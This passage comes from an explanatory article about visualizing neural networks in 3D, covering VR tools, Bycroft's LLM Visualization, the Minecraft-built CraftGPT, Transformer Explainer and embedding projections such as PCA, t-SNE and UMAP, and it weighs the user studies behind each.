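Oberhauser's own system, VR-ANN, is a newer attempt to draw everything. Neurons are spheres inside transparent boxes, and thicker lines stand for larger weights. Selecting a neuron hides all lines except its own and shows its incoming weights as numbers. After a run, the system colours the five most active routes green. Oberhauser argues that spreading the lines out in depth makes them easier to follow, which is plausible, but he has not yet run a user study. His largest example has 982 neurons in ten layers, with 83,500 connections if every layer is fully connected to the next. This network has fewer than 3% as many units as the MLP layers of Oskin's small language model.

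Early headset tools also could not draw the branching structure of large image classifiers. In ResNet50, a widely used classifier, data repeatedly take two paths at once: one copy goes through a few layers, another skips them, and the network adds the two together, much as a transformer does with its residual stream. A single row of boxes cannot show the second path. Inkarbekov and colleagues cite Linse and colleagues (2022) as observing that existing tools handled only networks without splits or joins, and could not feasibly render large popular designs such as ResNet50.

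Linse and colleagues built DeepVisionVR to get around this. As the review describes it, the software extracts the full graph of a model's calculations, including branches, from PyTorch, a common programming framework. Unity then draws the graph as connected conveyor belts. Users can move and resize layers, and look at feature maps, feature visualizations and charts of the weights. Linse and colleagues used the software to compare classifiers trained in three different ways, and concluded that the networks memorize images through fine, high-frequency patterns. They also proposed measures to make this memorization harder. Few other builders of headset systems report learning something about a network. But DeepVisionVR also runs on an ordinary screen, and feature visualizations are flat pictures, so the headset may have contributed nothing to the finding.

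A large network can still be hard to read once it is drawn. Inkarbekov and colleagues list cognitive load, the amount a person has to keep in mind at once, among the main problems of the field. The user has to make sense of complicated data while handling an unfamiliar environment and its controls. Low display resolution and motion sickness add to the difficulty. However, a headset can offer far more display area than a monitor. Nagasaka and Izuhara gave this as the reason for a 2021 prototype that surrounds the user with 3D layers and ordinary 2D charts.

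The review is a good guide to what people have built, but it overstates the results. It cites five studies for its claim that virtual reality has proven effective for understanding complex models, including the study with 14 participants and no comparison and the one with five people thinking aloud. Three of the 18 studies it covers are surveys.

Tools built for one kind of network may also fail on another. Rivera (2022), in *Visualizing Machine Learning in 3D*, adapted an existing Unity scene of a convolutional network for the Meta Quest 2 headset and tried to load a small image-classifying transformer into it, but the code was incompatible with the transformer's weights. He instead built a separate scene where the user takes a picture from a wall, puts it on a holder and reads the predicted label. The transformer works in this scene, but users cannot see inside it.

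### Covering, dragging and building

Several designers have let people interact with a network as well as look at it, and the simplest way is to change the input. Caffe2Unity connects the Unity game engine to Caffe, an older framework for running networks. Inkarbekov and colleagues describe how its users walk through the layers of AlexNet, an influential image classifier, and cover parts of the input picture to see how the network responds. The software also calculates Shapley values, which estimate how much each region of a picture contributes to a label. It compares the network's scores with and without that region and averages the difference over many combinations of the other regions.

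In the developers' demonstration, AlexNet recognized a photograph of a weasel mainly by its face. When they covered the most important part with a black rectangle, the answer changed to "guinea pig", and the network relied on the front of the animal's body instead. "Notebook" also scored higher than "weasel", apparently because the rectangle looked a bit like one. Covering part of a picture to find out what matters can therefore mislead, because the network may respond to the cover as an object. Viewers could have learned this from the same rectangle and heatmaps on a flat page.

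Lyu, Li and Wang, in *AIive*, went further and let people change the weights by hand. Their network floats in the air as glowing spheres, and two forces act between any two of them:

> attraction = k_a × W
>
> repulsion = k_r / d²

Here W is the weight between the two nodes, d is their distance, and the constants k_a and k_r set the strength of the forces. If W is positive and no other nodes interfere, the forces balance at d = √(k_r / (k_a × W)), so quadrupling a weight halves the distance. The distance between nodes therefore roughly indicates how strongly they are connected. With more nodes, the forces pull in conflicting directions, and the simulation has no friction to bring the graph to rest.

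The user can also drag a node to change its distances, and the system updates its weights to match. One tone rises in pitch with the network's accuracy, and another follows its loss, a measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The user can move a node around and listen for a good spot. Other gestures pull new neurons out of a layer or change the speed of training.

AIive's network sorts face photographs of 48 by 48 pixels into seven categories. The version illustrated in the paper has hidden layers of three and four neurons, which gives 6,912 weights from the input, 12 between the hidden layers and 28 to the output. Lyu and colleagues draw the entire input as one sphere and the entire output as another, so only the 12 weights between the hidden layers have individual lines that a person can reach. They present AIive as an early and partly artistic project and ran no user study.

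*Deep Learning Development Environment in Virtual Reality* (VanHorn, Zinn and Cobanoglu, 2019) describes a system in which users build the network themselves. It is intended for biomedical professionals without a background in machine learning, and the network sorts patches of tissue images into seven classes, such as tumour, blood and dead tissue. Three kinds of layer stand on a shelf to the user's left. The user grabs layers, places them in a row in front of them and presses a button to train the network. To discard a layer, the user throws it to the floor, where it vanishes. A ball above the row shrinks when a pooling layer shrinks the image, and after training each layer displays some of its activations.

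This comes closer to a game than anything else in this section, because the user has something to improve and a score to measure it. The score can be misleading in the quick mode, which trains on a small set of images, because the same design gives different accuracies from one run to the next. With 7,000 images, a fifth of them for testing, the random choice of test images alone can shift an accuracy of 80% by about two points either way. A player who swaps two layers and gains one point therefore can't yet tell whether the swap helped. VanHorn and colleagues offer a slower, more reliable mode for serious work, and limit the row to ten layers to keep waiting times short. Even after an introductory video, many users were unsure what problem they were solving.

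### Headset against desktop

Inkarbekov and colleagues describe a later study of this construction kit, by VanHorn and Çobanoğlu (2022), that did include a comparison. Non-experts built more accurate models and repaired faulty ones faster with it than with a leading drag-and-drop program, and they enjoyed it more. The accuracy and speed results are better evidence than any rating of enjoyment because they measure what people could do. However, the two programs differed in more than the display, so the advantage may have come from simpler choices or clearer feedback, which a desktop version could copy.

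Feijoo-Garcia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of the headset. At Purdue University, 29 people learned about a digit recognizer with a Meta Quest 3, and 27 learned the same material on a laptop. The headset group sat at a real desk and saw the network's layers as panels standing in a circle on top of it. They could draw digits, watch the network respond, and point at parts of it to read the activations. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions during the lesson.

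| | Headset | Laptop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers before the lesson, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Correct answers during the lesson, out of 6 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

The headset group was more satisfied and more willing to recommend the system, but did not learn more. Both usability scores were below 68, the usual benchmark for an average system, and some headset users complained of physical discomfort. Feijoo-Garcia and colleagues also report greater immersion with the headset, although the laptop group did not fill in the immersion questionnaire. The longer sessions they count as a sign of engagement could also be due to people still getting used to the controllers.

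The scores don't prove that the two versions teach equally well. A rough 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from 0.7 of a question worse with the headset to 0.3 better, and narrowing it would take many more participants. The groups were also not well matched, since 63% of the laptop group were graduate students, compared with 31% of the headset group.

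The headset had little chance to help with these questions. One was how many input neurons the network has, and another was what ReLU does with a negative number. A sentence of text can teach either answer. A fairer test of a 3D view would have been to ask which strokes of a drawing led the network to mistake an 8 for a 3.

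## Drawing every number of a language model, in the browser and in Minecraft

Most headset views of image classifiers leave out a network's connections or show only a few at a time. In 2023 Brendan Bycroft, a software engineer from New Zealand, published LLM Visualization, a web page that instead draws a whole small transformer in 3D, with one cell for every number in it. In September 2025 a Minecraft player known as Sammyuri released CraftGPT, a working language model made of the game's blocks. Drawing or building these models completely was possible only because both are tiny.

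### One letter on its way through Bycroft's viewer

Bycroft describes his page as showing the algorithm "down to every add & multiply". Its model takes six letters, each an A, B or C, and puts them in alphabetical order. According to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the model comes from a demonstration in minGPT, a teaching program by Andrej Karpathy.

Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024) puts its size at about 85,000 parameters. Nearly all of them are in three layers, which work on lists of 48 numbers. In a standard transformer, attention takes about 4 × 48² weights per layer and the MLP about 8 × 48²:

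> 3 × 12 × 48² = 82,944

The layers form a tower on the screen, with the letters at the top and the answer at the bottom. Blue cells are weights and green cells are activations. Pointing at a cell shows its value and how it was calculated. Text beside the tower explains each step, accompanied by an animation.

Suppose the letters are C B A B B C. The last C is a good one to follow, because the model predicts the first letter of its answer from that position. Leaving out some rescaling, this is what happens:

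1. One blue table has a column of 48 cells for each letter, and another has a column for each position. The model adds the column for C to the column for position six, cell by cell. The result is a green column of 48 numbers, the embedding of this C in this place.
2. Three attention heads each turn the green column into three shorter lists of 16 numbers, called the query, the key and the value. They do the same for the other letters. Each head then compares the query of the last C with the key of every letter so far, by multiplying matching numbers, adding up the products and dividing by √16. This gives six scores.
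3. The head turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If the A had a score of 2 and the other five letters had 0, the A would get 7.39 / 12.39 = 0.60 and the others 0.08 each. The head blends the six values in these proportions.
4. The blends from the three heads pass through another blue table, and the model adds the result to the green column. The MLP expands the column to 192 numbers, pushes the negative ones towards zero, shrinks the list back to 48 and adds that as well.
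5. After three such layers, a last table turns the column into three scores, and the exponential rule from step 3 turns these into probabilities for A, B and C. A should come out on top. The program appends the A and carries on in the same way until it has written A B B B C C.

People liked the page. Willison (2023), in *4th December 2023*, an entry on his link blog, called it beautifully crafted. Downes (2025), in *LLM Visualization*, wrote that viewers can learn how language models work from it even if they don't understand the mathematics. He writes about education for a living, which gives his opinion some weight, but he didn't test the claim on anyone.

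The viewer also includes three larger models, among them GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *GPT Visualizations*, Armstrong was most struck by the difference in scale, which he thought screenshots could not convey. Conveying scale is an advantage of a scene the user can fly through, but a limited one here, since Bycroft's page shows only the shapes of the larger models and doesn't load the weights needed to run them.

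### A use for the third dimension

Most of Bycroft's tables are flat, and he uses the third dimension mainly to arrange them. PyTorch's *Inside the Matrix* (2023) presents a tool called mm that makes better use of depth. It builds on the observation that matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a transformer's running time, is inherently three-dimensional.

Take the step in which the MLP expands six lists of 48 numbers into six lists of 192. Each number in the result is a sum of 48 products:

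> C[i, j] = A[i, 1] × B[1, j] + A[i, 2] × B[2, j] + … + A[i, 48] × B[48, j]

Here i is the letter's position, j is the place in the new list, and a third index counts through the 48 products. The products fill a box of 6 × 192 × 48 = 55,296 cells. The input table fits on one face of this box and the weights on another. Adding up the products along the third direction gives the result, which fits on a third face. Every direction in this picture has a meaning, unlike in a scene that places units side by side in file order. The picture shows the arithmetic of multiplying tables, which is the same whatever the tables contain.

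The mm tool can also show attention heads with real weights, and later web pages draw GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) processing a prompt. *GPT-2's Attention Weights, Visualized*, by Parhar, puts the tokens on both horizontal axes and stacks the heads of one layer along the vertical axis, with a point for every share of attention. A prompt of ten tokens gives 12 heads × 10 × 10 = 1,200 points per layer. The number grows with the square of the prompt's length, so 100 tokens give 120,000.

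AInauten News' *Show HN* (2026) reports on LLM-Visualized, which a developer released in March 2026. The tool shows activations and attention scores from a real run of GPT-2 small, in both 3D and 2D. Because both views show the same model, it could be a starting point for comparing 3D with 2D.

However, not every animation of a transformer shows data from a real model. luma.gl's *Inside a Transformer* animates signal pulses, an attention map and hidden activations for a prompt that the user picks, but its weights and probabilities are made up. The page discloses this, and made-up values do no harm when explaining the order of the steps. But a user who explored both this scene and LLM-Visualized could not tell from the graphics which one contained measurements.

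### A language model made of blocks

Minecraft is a building game whose world is made of cubes a metre wide. One of its materials, redstone, behaves like electrical wiring, and players have used it to build doors, calculators and whole computers. Sammyuri had earlier used redstone to build a simple version of Minecraft inside Minecraft.

CraftGPT took him many months. Tom's Hardware's *Famed gamer creates working 5 million parameter ChatGPT AI model in Minecraft* gives its dimensions: 5,087,280 parameters, six layers, embeddings of 240 numbers, a vocabulary of 1,920 tokens and room for 64 tokens of conversation. A standard transformer of this size without biases has exactly that many parameters:

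| Part of the model | Parameters |
| --- | --- |
| Token embeddings | 1,920 × 240 = 460,800 |
| Position embeddings | 64 × 240 = 15,360 |
| Attention and MLPs | 6 × 12 × 240² = 4,147,200 |
| Rescaling steps | 13 × 240 = 3,120 |
| Output table | 1,920 × 240 = 460,800 |
| Total | 5,087,280 |

Apart from its size and material, CraftGPT is an ordinary language model. Sammyuri trained it outside the game, in Python, on TinyChat, a collection of simple English conversations. He then rounded most of the weights to 8 bits and stored them in the build. PC Gamer reports that he stopped at five million parameters because his old laptop could not handle more.

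The player types a message on a giant keyboard and waits for the model's reply. GamesRadar+'s *Want a ChatGPT response that takes 2 hours?* quotes some of the exchanges in Sammyuri's video. When asked how it was, the model replied that it was feeling quite happy. It also answered yes when asked whether it knew it was a machine, and called this interesting, "especially with new technology and technology". Sammyuri warns that the video shows the model at its best and that the model often goes off topic or produces garbage.

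### Multiplying with redstone

Redstone wire is either on or off, so a row of wires can represent a number in binary. Two joined wires give a signal if either is on, and a redstone torch inverts its input. Together, these can form an AND gate, which gives a signal only if both inputs are on. An AND gate therefore multiplies two binary digits, since their product is 1 only if both are 1.

Longer numbers need the method that children learn for decimals. To multiply 6 (110) by 5 (101), the circuit makes a copy of 110 for each 1 in 101, shifts each copy to the right place, and adds them:

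> 110 + 11000 = 11110, which is 30

A matrix product is many of these multiplications with the results added up. If a position has the activations 6 and 3, and a weight table has the rows (5, 2) and (1, 4), the outputs are

> 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 36
>
> 6 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 18

The circuit fetches one activation and its weight at a time, multiplies them, adds the product to a running total, and stores the total at the end of the row. CraftGPT needs 240 × 240 = 57,600 multiplications for one of its smaller tables and about 4.6 million for each token.

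Redstone circuits are slow. *16 bit multiplier* (_Mystery_Man, 2020) describes a circuit that multiplies by shifting and adding, at two additions a second. A 16-bit multiplication can take 16 additions, or eight seconds. A single multiplier like this would need more than a year to produce one of CraftGPT's tokens. CraftGPT has several matrix multipliers and stores results from earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to repeat that work. It still takes about two hours per reply on special server software that runs the game about 40,000 times faster than normal. At normal speed, a reply would take about 80,000 hours, or nine years, though TechSpot reports more than ten.

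### Standing inside CraftGPT

The build fills a box of 1,020 by 260 by 1,656 blocks, more than a mile from end to end. The video follows the data from the tokenizer, which turns letters into token numbers, through the store of embeddings and the multipliers to the unit that produces the reply. A visitor can get a sense of how much of a language model is storage and how much is calculation, which a diagram with one box per part would not show.

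Close up, the player sees red wires that are bright, dull or dark. According to the University of Maryland's guide to redstone logic, brightness shows only how far a wire is from its source of power, so a dull wire that is on does the same job as a bright one. Anyone who has used Bycroft's viewer or a digit recognizer on a web page would mistake a bright wire for a large number. To read a single activation, the player has to find all the wires that carry its digits, note which are on, and work out the number.

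The circuits are also hard to follow. A full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carry, is easy to recognize when built from separate gates. But according to a second page of the University of Maryland guide, players have made the design smaller by exploiting quirks of redstone, and the most efficient version is harder to understand. A builder who has to fit in five million parameters has good reason to prefer compact circuits to readable ones.

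Speed is also a problem in Minecraft. At normal speed, a visitor can watch a carry move along an adder but would have to stay for years to see the model produce a sentence. At 40,000 times normal speed, the game runs about 800,000 updates a second, and a screen might show 60 of them. A web page can slow down for the step that matters and skip the next million, as Bycroft's does.

### How far complete depiction can go

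CraftGPT's box has a volume of 439,171,200 blocks. Dividing by the number of parameters gives

> 439,171,200 / 5,087,280 ≈ 86 blocks per parameter

At this rate GPT-2 small would need about 10.7 billion blocks. Current open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, vary widely in size. Qwen 3.8 27B, which Willison was running on his laptop in November 2026, has 27 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The last two columns below assume a square build as tall as CraftGPT and a player who walks at the game's usual 4.3 blocks a second.

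| Model | Volume in blocks | Length of one side | Time to walk across |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CraftGPT | 439 million | 1.3 km | 5 minutes |
| GPT-2 small | 10.7 billion | 6.4 km | 25 minutes |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.3 trillion | 95 km | 6 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 242 trillion | 964 km | 62 hours |

These figures are rough. GamesRadar+ points out that much of the 439 million is air, so there are considerably fewer actual blocks. A larger model could reduce the volume per parameter by sharing its multipliers among more weights, while a longer memory for conversation would increase it.

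Even Kimi K3 would fit easily into a Minecraft world, which is about 60 million blocks wide, but the computer would run out of memory. CraftGPT needs at least 32 gigabytes to load, and scaled up in proportion, Kimi K3 would need over 17 million. Even if it loaded, a visitor who walked for 62 hours would pass only a thin strip of the model, with nothing to show which parts mattered for the question at hand.

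### Why the numbers don't explain the model

Size is only part of the difficulty. Bycroft's model is small enough to inspect cell by cell, but when he released the page he said it wouldn't be much help with understanding what each layer does. He had set out to show the algorithm, and he recommended the page for learning the steps and thinking about how to make them faster.

The steps are the same in every transformer of this design. If someone replaced the 85,000 weights with random numbers, the walkthrough would still describe each step correctly, but the network would output the wrong letters. The network's ability to sort must therefore come from the pattern of its weights, and the walkthrough doesn't describe that pattern.

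The network could sort C B A B B C by counting. A head that attends equally to all six letters and copies a marker for each would produce the proportions 1/6 A, 1/2 B and 1/3 C. An MLP could use these proportions and the position being filled to choose A for the first position, B for the next three and C for the last two. Alternatively, the network could check whether the input contains any more copies of the last letter it wrote. Both methods give the right answer, and both would appear on the screen as columns of green cells that change from layer to layer.

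Telling them apart requires experimenting on the network. There are only 3⁶ = 729 possible inputs, so a researcher could run them all, look for an activation that tracks the count of As, change it, and see whether the model writes one A too many. Bycroft's page doesn't let users enter other letters or change activations.

*Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes the same experience with an even smaller network, which its author had trained to add binary numbers. He had reduced it to a manageable number of parameters but could not work out what it did by looking at them. Many were close to round values such as 0, 1 or 0.5, so he rounded those, let training adjust the rest, and repeated this several times until the network was again adding perfectly. Clear patterns appeared in the weights only after he had changed the network into one that was easier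 to read, which a better display could not have done.

This is much less likely to work for a large language model, because there is no reason for its weights to be near round values. Researchers therefore work with features instead. A complete view can still be a good way to learn what a transformer is, and most people have used Bycroft's for that.

### Teaching with and without depth

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the best-tested 2D alternative to 3D interfaces. It is a web page that runs GPT-2 small in the user's browser on any text the user types. Coloured bands flow from left to right through one layer and one attention head at a time, and the page shows the arithmetic only when the user clicks on a part.

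Users can also adjust the temperature, a setting that divides the scores before the model turns them into probabilities. With scores of 2 and 0 for two tokens, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. A temperature of 2 halves the scores and gives 0.73 and 0.27, so the model picks the less likely token more often. People often describe temperature as a creativity control, and here they can see how it changes the probabilities.

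Cho and colleagues criticize Bycroft's viewer for showing all the details at once, which they think may overwhelm beginners, and for not accepting users' own text. Their study compared Transformer Explainer with an illustrated blog post and a popular video series on the same material, so it didn't test whether Bycroft's viewer overwhelms beginners.

Ninety people with little knowledge of generative AI each studied one of the three for up to 45 minutes, then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz. The Transformer Explainer group got 73.3% right, significantly more than either other group. It did particularly well on how the model turns scores into a choice of token, which users could experiment with. Quiz results were comparatively low on the MLP, the one topic without interactive elements of its own.

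Designers of 3D views can learn the most from the video group. Its members rated their understanding about as highly as the Transformer Explainer group did, but their quiz results were as low as those of the blog readers. One member rated their understanding 4 out of 5 but admitted to not remembering the details during the quiz. If Cho and colleagues had asked people only how much they understood, the video would have seemed about as effective as Transformer Explainer.

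The researchers dropped 38 of the original 128 participants for inattention, judged partly by questions about their assigned material, so the three groups may have lost different kinds of people. The quiz came right after the lesson and covered transformers in general, such as why a model has several attention heads. Participants didn't have to explain why GPT-2 gave a particular answer. Despite these weaknesses, the study measured what people knew, which is rare in this field.

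Sharma and Rawassizadeh gave their students Bycroft's 3D walkthrough, the only 3D tool among the six they compared with NeuroViz. The six also included Transformer Explainer. NeuroViz is 2D and shows how a small network trains. Green pulses show activations moving forward through the network, red pulses show the error moving back, and each weight changes only when the error reaches it.

| Tool | Usability, out of 100 |
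| --- | --- |
| NeuroViz | 80.97 |
| TensorFlow Playground, a flat page for training small networks | 77.82 |
| Bycroft's LLM Visualization | 67.18 |
| Transformer Explainer | 66.85 |

NeuroViz and TensorFlow Playground explain networks with a handful of units, while the two tools at the bottom explain a transformer, a harder subject for such a short session, so the ratings don't show that flat views are better. It is more useful to compare the two transformer tools with each other. Their ratings differ by a third of a point, far less than the spread among the participants. Sharma and Rawassizadeh collected the ratings for both in a separate phase and left them out of the final ranking. The two tools also came within 0.04 of a point of each other, on scales from 1 to 5, for how demanding they were and how much people trusted them.

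## Moving through maps of words and concepts

Bycroft's viewer and CraftGPT arrange numbers by their place in the calculation. A map of embeddings arranges words by similarity instead, so a person can move from "doctor" to "nurse" without passing any weights. Such a map is easy to build, but the user can't see what the projection has distorted.

### From a table of numbers to a room

Brown University's *Tutorial: Visualizing Word Embeddings in 3D Using Unity + Meta Quest* works with 64 words: 16 emotions, 16 professions, 16 moral concepts and 16 words about nature. Building the map takes three steps:

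1. Collect the vectors. A script looks up each word in GloVe, a published set of embeddings with 300 numbers per word, and saves a table of 64 × 300 = 19,200 numbers.
2. Project them. UMAP reduces each word's 300 numbers to three, leaving 192 in total.
3. Render them. The Unity game engine draws a sphere at each position, and the user walks among the spheres in a Meta Quest 3 headset.

GloVe gives a word the same embedding in every sentence. To map a language model instead, a designer runs it on some text and saves the activations at a chosen layer. To map the features of a sparse autoencoder, a designer can use each feature's direction as its row in the table of vectors. Some designers project the data in two steps. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, reduces 4,096 activations per image to 50 values with one method and then to three with another.

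### How the projections work

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest of the common methods. It subtracts the average from all the vectors and looks for the direction in which they vary most. For N vectors x₁ to x_N and a direction u of length 1,

> variance along u = (1/N) Σ (u · xᵢ)²

PCA takes the direction with the largest variance as the first axis, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. If the variances along these axes are λ₁, λ₂, … λ_d, a 3D scene keeps this share of the total:

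> (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

Keeping a high share of the variance doesn't guarantee that the distance between any particular pair of words is preserved. For example, suppose PCA reduces four words with the coordinates (3, 3), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, −3) to one number each. The variance is 9 along the diagonal through the first and last words and 1 perpendicular to it, so PCA keeps 90% of the total. But the two middle words both become zero, although they were 2.8 apart.

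PCA keeps parallel lines parallel. In some embeddings, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". If the two steps are exactly equal in 300 dimensions, they are also equal on a PCA map. They may not be equal on a t-SNE or UMAP map, because those methods are designed to keep neighbours together and let other distances change.

t-SNE gives each pair of points a number p, which is large if they are close in the original space, and a number q, which is large if they are close on the map. All the p's add up to 1, and so do all the q's. The method then moves the points around to reduce

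> Σ p × log(p / q)

If two close neighbours, with p = 0.1, end up far apart on the map, with q = 0.01, they add 0.23 to the sum. If two unrelated points, with p = 0.01, end up close together, with q = 0.1, they subtract 0.02. Crowding unrelated points together still raises the sum indirectly, because it leaves less q for real neighbours. The map therefore shows which points are neighbours more reliably than it shows how far apart two groups are.

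UMAP connects each point to its nearest neighbours and looks for a layout that keeps connected points close. The designer chooses how many neighbours to count and how tightly to pack the points, and repeated runs can give different maps. *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions?* warns that many people treat t-SNE as the best available method without knowing how to interpret its results. It cites a survey in which most people who used projections for data analysis struggled or failed.

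### Five concepts that don't fit

No method can fit every arrangement into three dimensions. Suppose five concepts are equally unrelated, so every pair should be 1 metre apart. On a flat page, at most three points can be equally far from one another, as the corners of a triangle. In three dimensions the limit is four, at the corners of a triangular pyramid. A fifth point can be 1 metre from three of them, but it will then be 1.63 metres from the fourth. A visitor would think those two concepts were especially unrelated, though nothing in the data sets them apart.

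Larger sets of unrelated concepts fit even less well. With n equally distant points, the variance is the same along n − 1 perpendicular directions, so PCA can keep only 2/(n − 1) of it in two dimensions and 3/(n − 1) in three.

| Equally unrelated concepts | Variance kept on a flat map | Variance kept in 3D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 50% | 75% |
| 20 | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Real embeddings have more structure than this, and maps of them keep more. But the table shows why a third dimension can greatly improve a map of a handful of concepts and barely improve a map of a hundred.

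### What projections have revealed about language models

Projections can still lead to discoveries. ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), from the blog track of a machine learning conference, examines GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B, a model with 32 layers. The researchers ran passages from old books through both and recorded the activations at six points in every layer. (The post gives GPT-2's size as 774 million parameters, but its layer numbers, 0 to 11, fit the version with 124 million.)

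Their main finding is that, in the middle layers, what attention adds to the residual stream occupies one region of the map and what the MLPs add occupies another. The separation appears in both models, with both PCA and UMAP, and in repeated runs of UMAP. The researchers believe they are the first to document it. They didn't alter the activations to test whether the separation affects the models' predictions, which Gurnee and colleagues did for the curve they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

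The post also confirms that GPT-2 represents positions in a text along a kind of helix. The researchers averaged the activations for each position, kept six PCA dimensions and plotted all 15 pairs of dimensions in 2D. Every plot showed a clear pattern. A single 3D scene could show only part of the helix, as with the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In LLaMa, the early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud, and the pattern disappears in the later dimensions.

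To make the pictures readable, the researchers often left out the activations at the first position in a text, which are so large that they hide the differences among the rest. They also scaled vectors to equal length to keep the later layers from dominating, and averaged over texts or positions to reduce clutter. A visitor to a finished 3D map would see the results of these choices without knowing about them.

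UMAP also caused problems on some maps of LLaMa, where a few distant points squeezed everything else into a small area. A full day of adjusting the settings didn't fix this. In one text, the only such point out of 90,068 came from the full stop after "Russian Pancakes". Another text had 137, nearly all from a vertical bar used in formatting. UMAP put the outliers from the two texts almost on top of each other. But the cosine similarity between the full stop and one of the bars was only about 0.08, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. In a headset, the two points would look closely related, even to someone who walked around them.

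### SemanticGPT in a headset and on a screen

*SemanticGPT In-Class User Study* (Desai, 2026) compared a 3D map of GPT-2 with a flat version. SemanticGPT, a project for a course at Brown University, shows how the model's embedding of an ambiguous word changes from layer to layer. Eight classmates used it in a Meta Quest 3 headset and as a flat Unity page in a browser. Four began with the headset and four with the flat page, so that practice would not always favour the same version.

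The test sentences contained the word "bat" or "bank". The students stepped through 13 stages of the model and named the group of words that the ambiguous word moved towards. The correct answers were animals for a bat in a cave, sports for a bat that someone swings, finance for a bank that takes deposits, and nature for a river bank.

| | Headset | Flat page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
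| Mental demand, from 1 to 7 (lower is better) | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| Physical demand | 2.25 | 1.62 |
| Effort | 3.00 | 3.75 |
| Frustration | 2.75 | 3.38 |
| Students who found clusters easier to identify | 8 | 0 |
| Students who found the word's path easier to understand | 6 | 2 |
| Students who preferred it for learning | 6 | 1 |

One student had no preference for learning. None of the differences in demand, effort or frustration was statistically significant.

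Desai concludes that VR is "unambiguously better" for identifying which sense a word takes on, because all eight students found this easier in the headset. If they had chosen at random, the probability of all eight choosing the same version would have been 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.008, so the preference is unlikely to be chance. But it may partly reflect the novelty of the headset or goodwill towards a classmate's project.

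But the students' task was to identify the word's sense, and they got it wrong about half the time in both versions. The vote shows that the task felt easier in the headset, but the accuracy result doesn't support the claim that they did it better. Desai also writes that VR helps people feel more confident but doesn't help them get hard sentences right, which fits the data much better than "unambiguously better" does. Feeling surer while making as many mistakes is a disadvantage for someone trying to understand a network.

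The study doesn't show that the two versions are equally accurate either. Assuming the answers are independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 28 percentage points lower in the headset to 41 points higher.

The answer key may also be a problem, because it reflects what the sentences mean to a person. GPT-2 may not have moved the words to the groups in the key, or the projection may have hidden the movement. The questions about the swung bat and the river bank were hard in both versions. If a sentence mentioned the river after the bank, the embedding of "bank" could not reflect it, because GPT-2's attention doesn't use later words. A student who read the map correctly would then get the question wrong. Checking each answer against the distances between the original embeddings would separate the students' errors from those of the model or the map.

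The students commented that clusters that overlapped on the flat page looked separate when they moved around them in the headset. A few remarks suggested that the flat page made it easier to trace a word's path, because large jumps between layers stood out from a fixed viewpoint. However, six of the eight students still preferred the headset for understanding the path.

### Reading distances with one's feet

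A second study on Brown University's VR wiki had nine participants and used GloVe embeddings. It compared the headset with two flat maps, a "noisy" one and a "clean" one using the two PCA dimensions that best separated the categories. One question was whether "doctor" is closer to "nurse" or to "engineer". 78% of participants answered incorrectly with the noisy map, while 78% answered correctly in the headset.

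This result is weaker evidence for 3D than it looks. The noisy map had placed "doctor" near "engineer", so the people who answered incorrectly had read it correctly. The question compared a bad projection with a better one, and didn't test whether people read distances better in 3D than in 2D.

The clean map is a fairer comparison. Nine participants each tried to assign three mystery dots to their categories. They got an average of 1.56 right in the headset and 1.0 with the clean flat map, or 14 and 9 of 27 answers in total. Guessing among four categories would give about seven. The result favours 3D, but nine people are too few to confirm it.

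Finding words was harder. A label appeared only when the user pointed at a sphere, and one participant needed "many tries" to find a single word. Some who moved far from the cloud struggled to reorient themselves. The wiki recommends permanent labels, a cloud two or three metres across and a button that returns the user to the starting point.

The project relies on people's lifetime of experience with distances in metres, which should help them understand distances between embeddings. But the wiki warns that long distances on a UMAP map are unreliable. A user may correctly judge that one word is twice as far away as another and still learn nothing true about the embeddings. Anyone who wants to let people walk from word to word through a language model faces the same problem.

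Syed, also at Brown, replaced the spheres with coloured fog that shows the density of each category, and added lines along which the mixture of categories changes fastest. A probe shows the mixture at any point. The fog makes boundaries easier to see, but it comes from smoothing the UMAP positions, so it repeats their distortions. The probe also returns a value for empty space between two words, where the embeddings may contain nothing.

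### Finding groups in a cloud of points

Researchers have also compared 2D and 3D views of many other kinds of data. The survey *Immersive Analytics with Abstract 3D Visualizations* notes that specialists often criticize using 3D for abstract data, which has no natural position in space, and calls for more basic research.

The broadest evidence against 3D scatterplots comes from *Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices* (Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory, 2013). The researchers applied four projection methods to 75 datasets and drew the results in three ways: as a flat plot, as a 3D plot that viewers could rotate on a screen, and as a scatterplot matrix, which is a grid of flat plots for different pairs of dimensions. Two trained people each spent about 80 hours on the resulting 816 displays, rating how clearly each coloured group stood apart from the others on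 a scale from 1 to 5.

Sedlmair and colleagues counted a more complicated display as useful if it raised the score of at least one group by two points. The table shows how many datasets each display was useful for.

| Projection method | Flat plot was enough | Matrix added something | 3D added something more | No display showed groups | Projection failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | 43 | 18 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
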